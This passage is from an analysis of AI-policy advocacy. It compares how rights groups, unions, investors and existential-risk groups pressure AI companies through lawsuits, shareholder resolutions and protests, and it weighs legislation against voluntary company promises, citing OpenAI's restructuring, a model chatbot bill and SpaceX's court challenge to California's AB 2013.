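Rights groups, unions and allied investors are the main users of tools that depend on legal rights. They file shareholder resolutions, bring data-protection complaints and supported the charity-law case against OpenAI's conversion. Existential-risk groups rely more on protests, open letters and former insiders. Think tanks rarely use any of these methods, probably because an institute that advises companies on safety frameworks would lose its access if it sued them. Existential-risk groups worked for the same result as the rights groups, unions and investors mainly in the November lawsuit and the OpenAI restructuring.

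Nobody has counted full-time staff by whether they target companies or governments, but the available evidence suggests that far fewer do adversarial work on companies, at least among existential-risk groups. ControlAI alone had up to 15 employees working mainly to persuade legislators, and the advocates Jason Green-Lowe counted mostly worked in government relations and communications. The Midas Project has only a few staff. The gap shrinks if evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are included, but they work with the companies' permission. It may reverse for consumer harms, where commercial law firms can expect a share of any damages. Persuading a company to keep a promise about catastrophic risk earns no fee, so that work depends on donors.

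The scarcity of this work doesn't prove that donors should pay for more of it. A law binds every company, including those that don't care about their reputation, and xAI's low grades on safety suggest that such companies exist. OpenAI made the same point in its reply to Florida, which asked for rules that "apply to the entire AI industry". Companies can also easily drop voluntary promises, as they did with the pause pledges. Even the successes in this section depended on law. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in charge because two attorneys general could have blocked the alternative, and the November suit rests entirely on statutes that California's legislators and voters had already approved.

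The Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's group Fairplay wrote a model chatbot bill in January 2026, and legislators in seven states had introduced it by July, according to Consumer Federation of America (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the federal version, later joined the suit against the five companies.

Legislation works better than outside pressure when legislators are willing to pass it, but companies can challenge laws in court. SpaceX's AI division is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. Legal experts fear that an appeal ruling could undermine AI disclosure laws across the country even if the company loses (Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). A broad ruling for SpaceX would also deprive outside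 campaigners of much of their evidence. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relied on a safety framework that SB 53 had required the company to publish.
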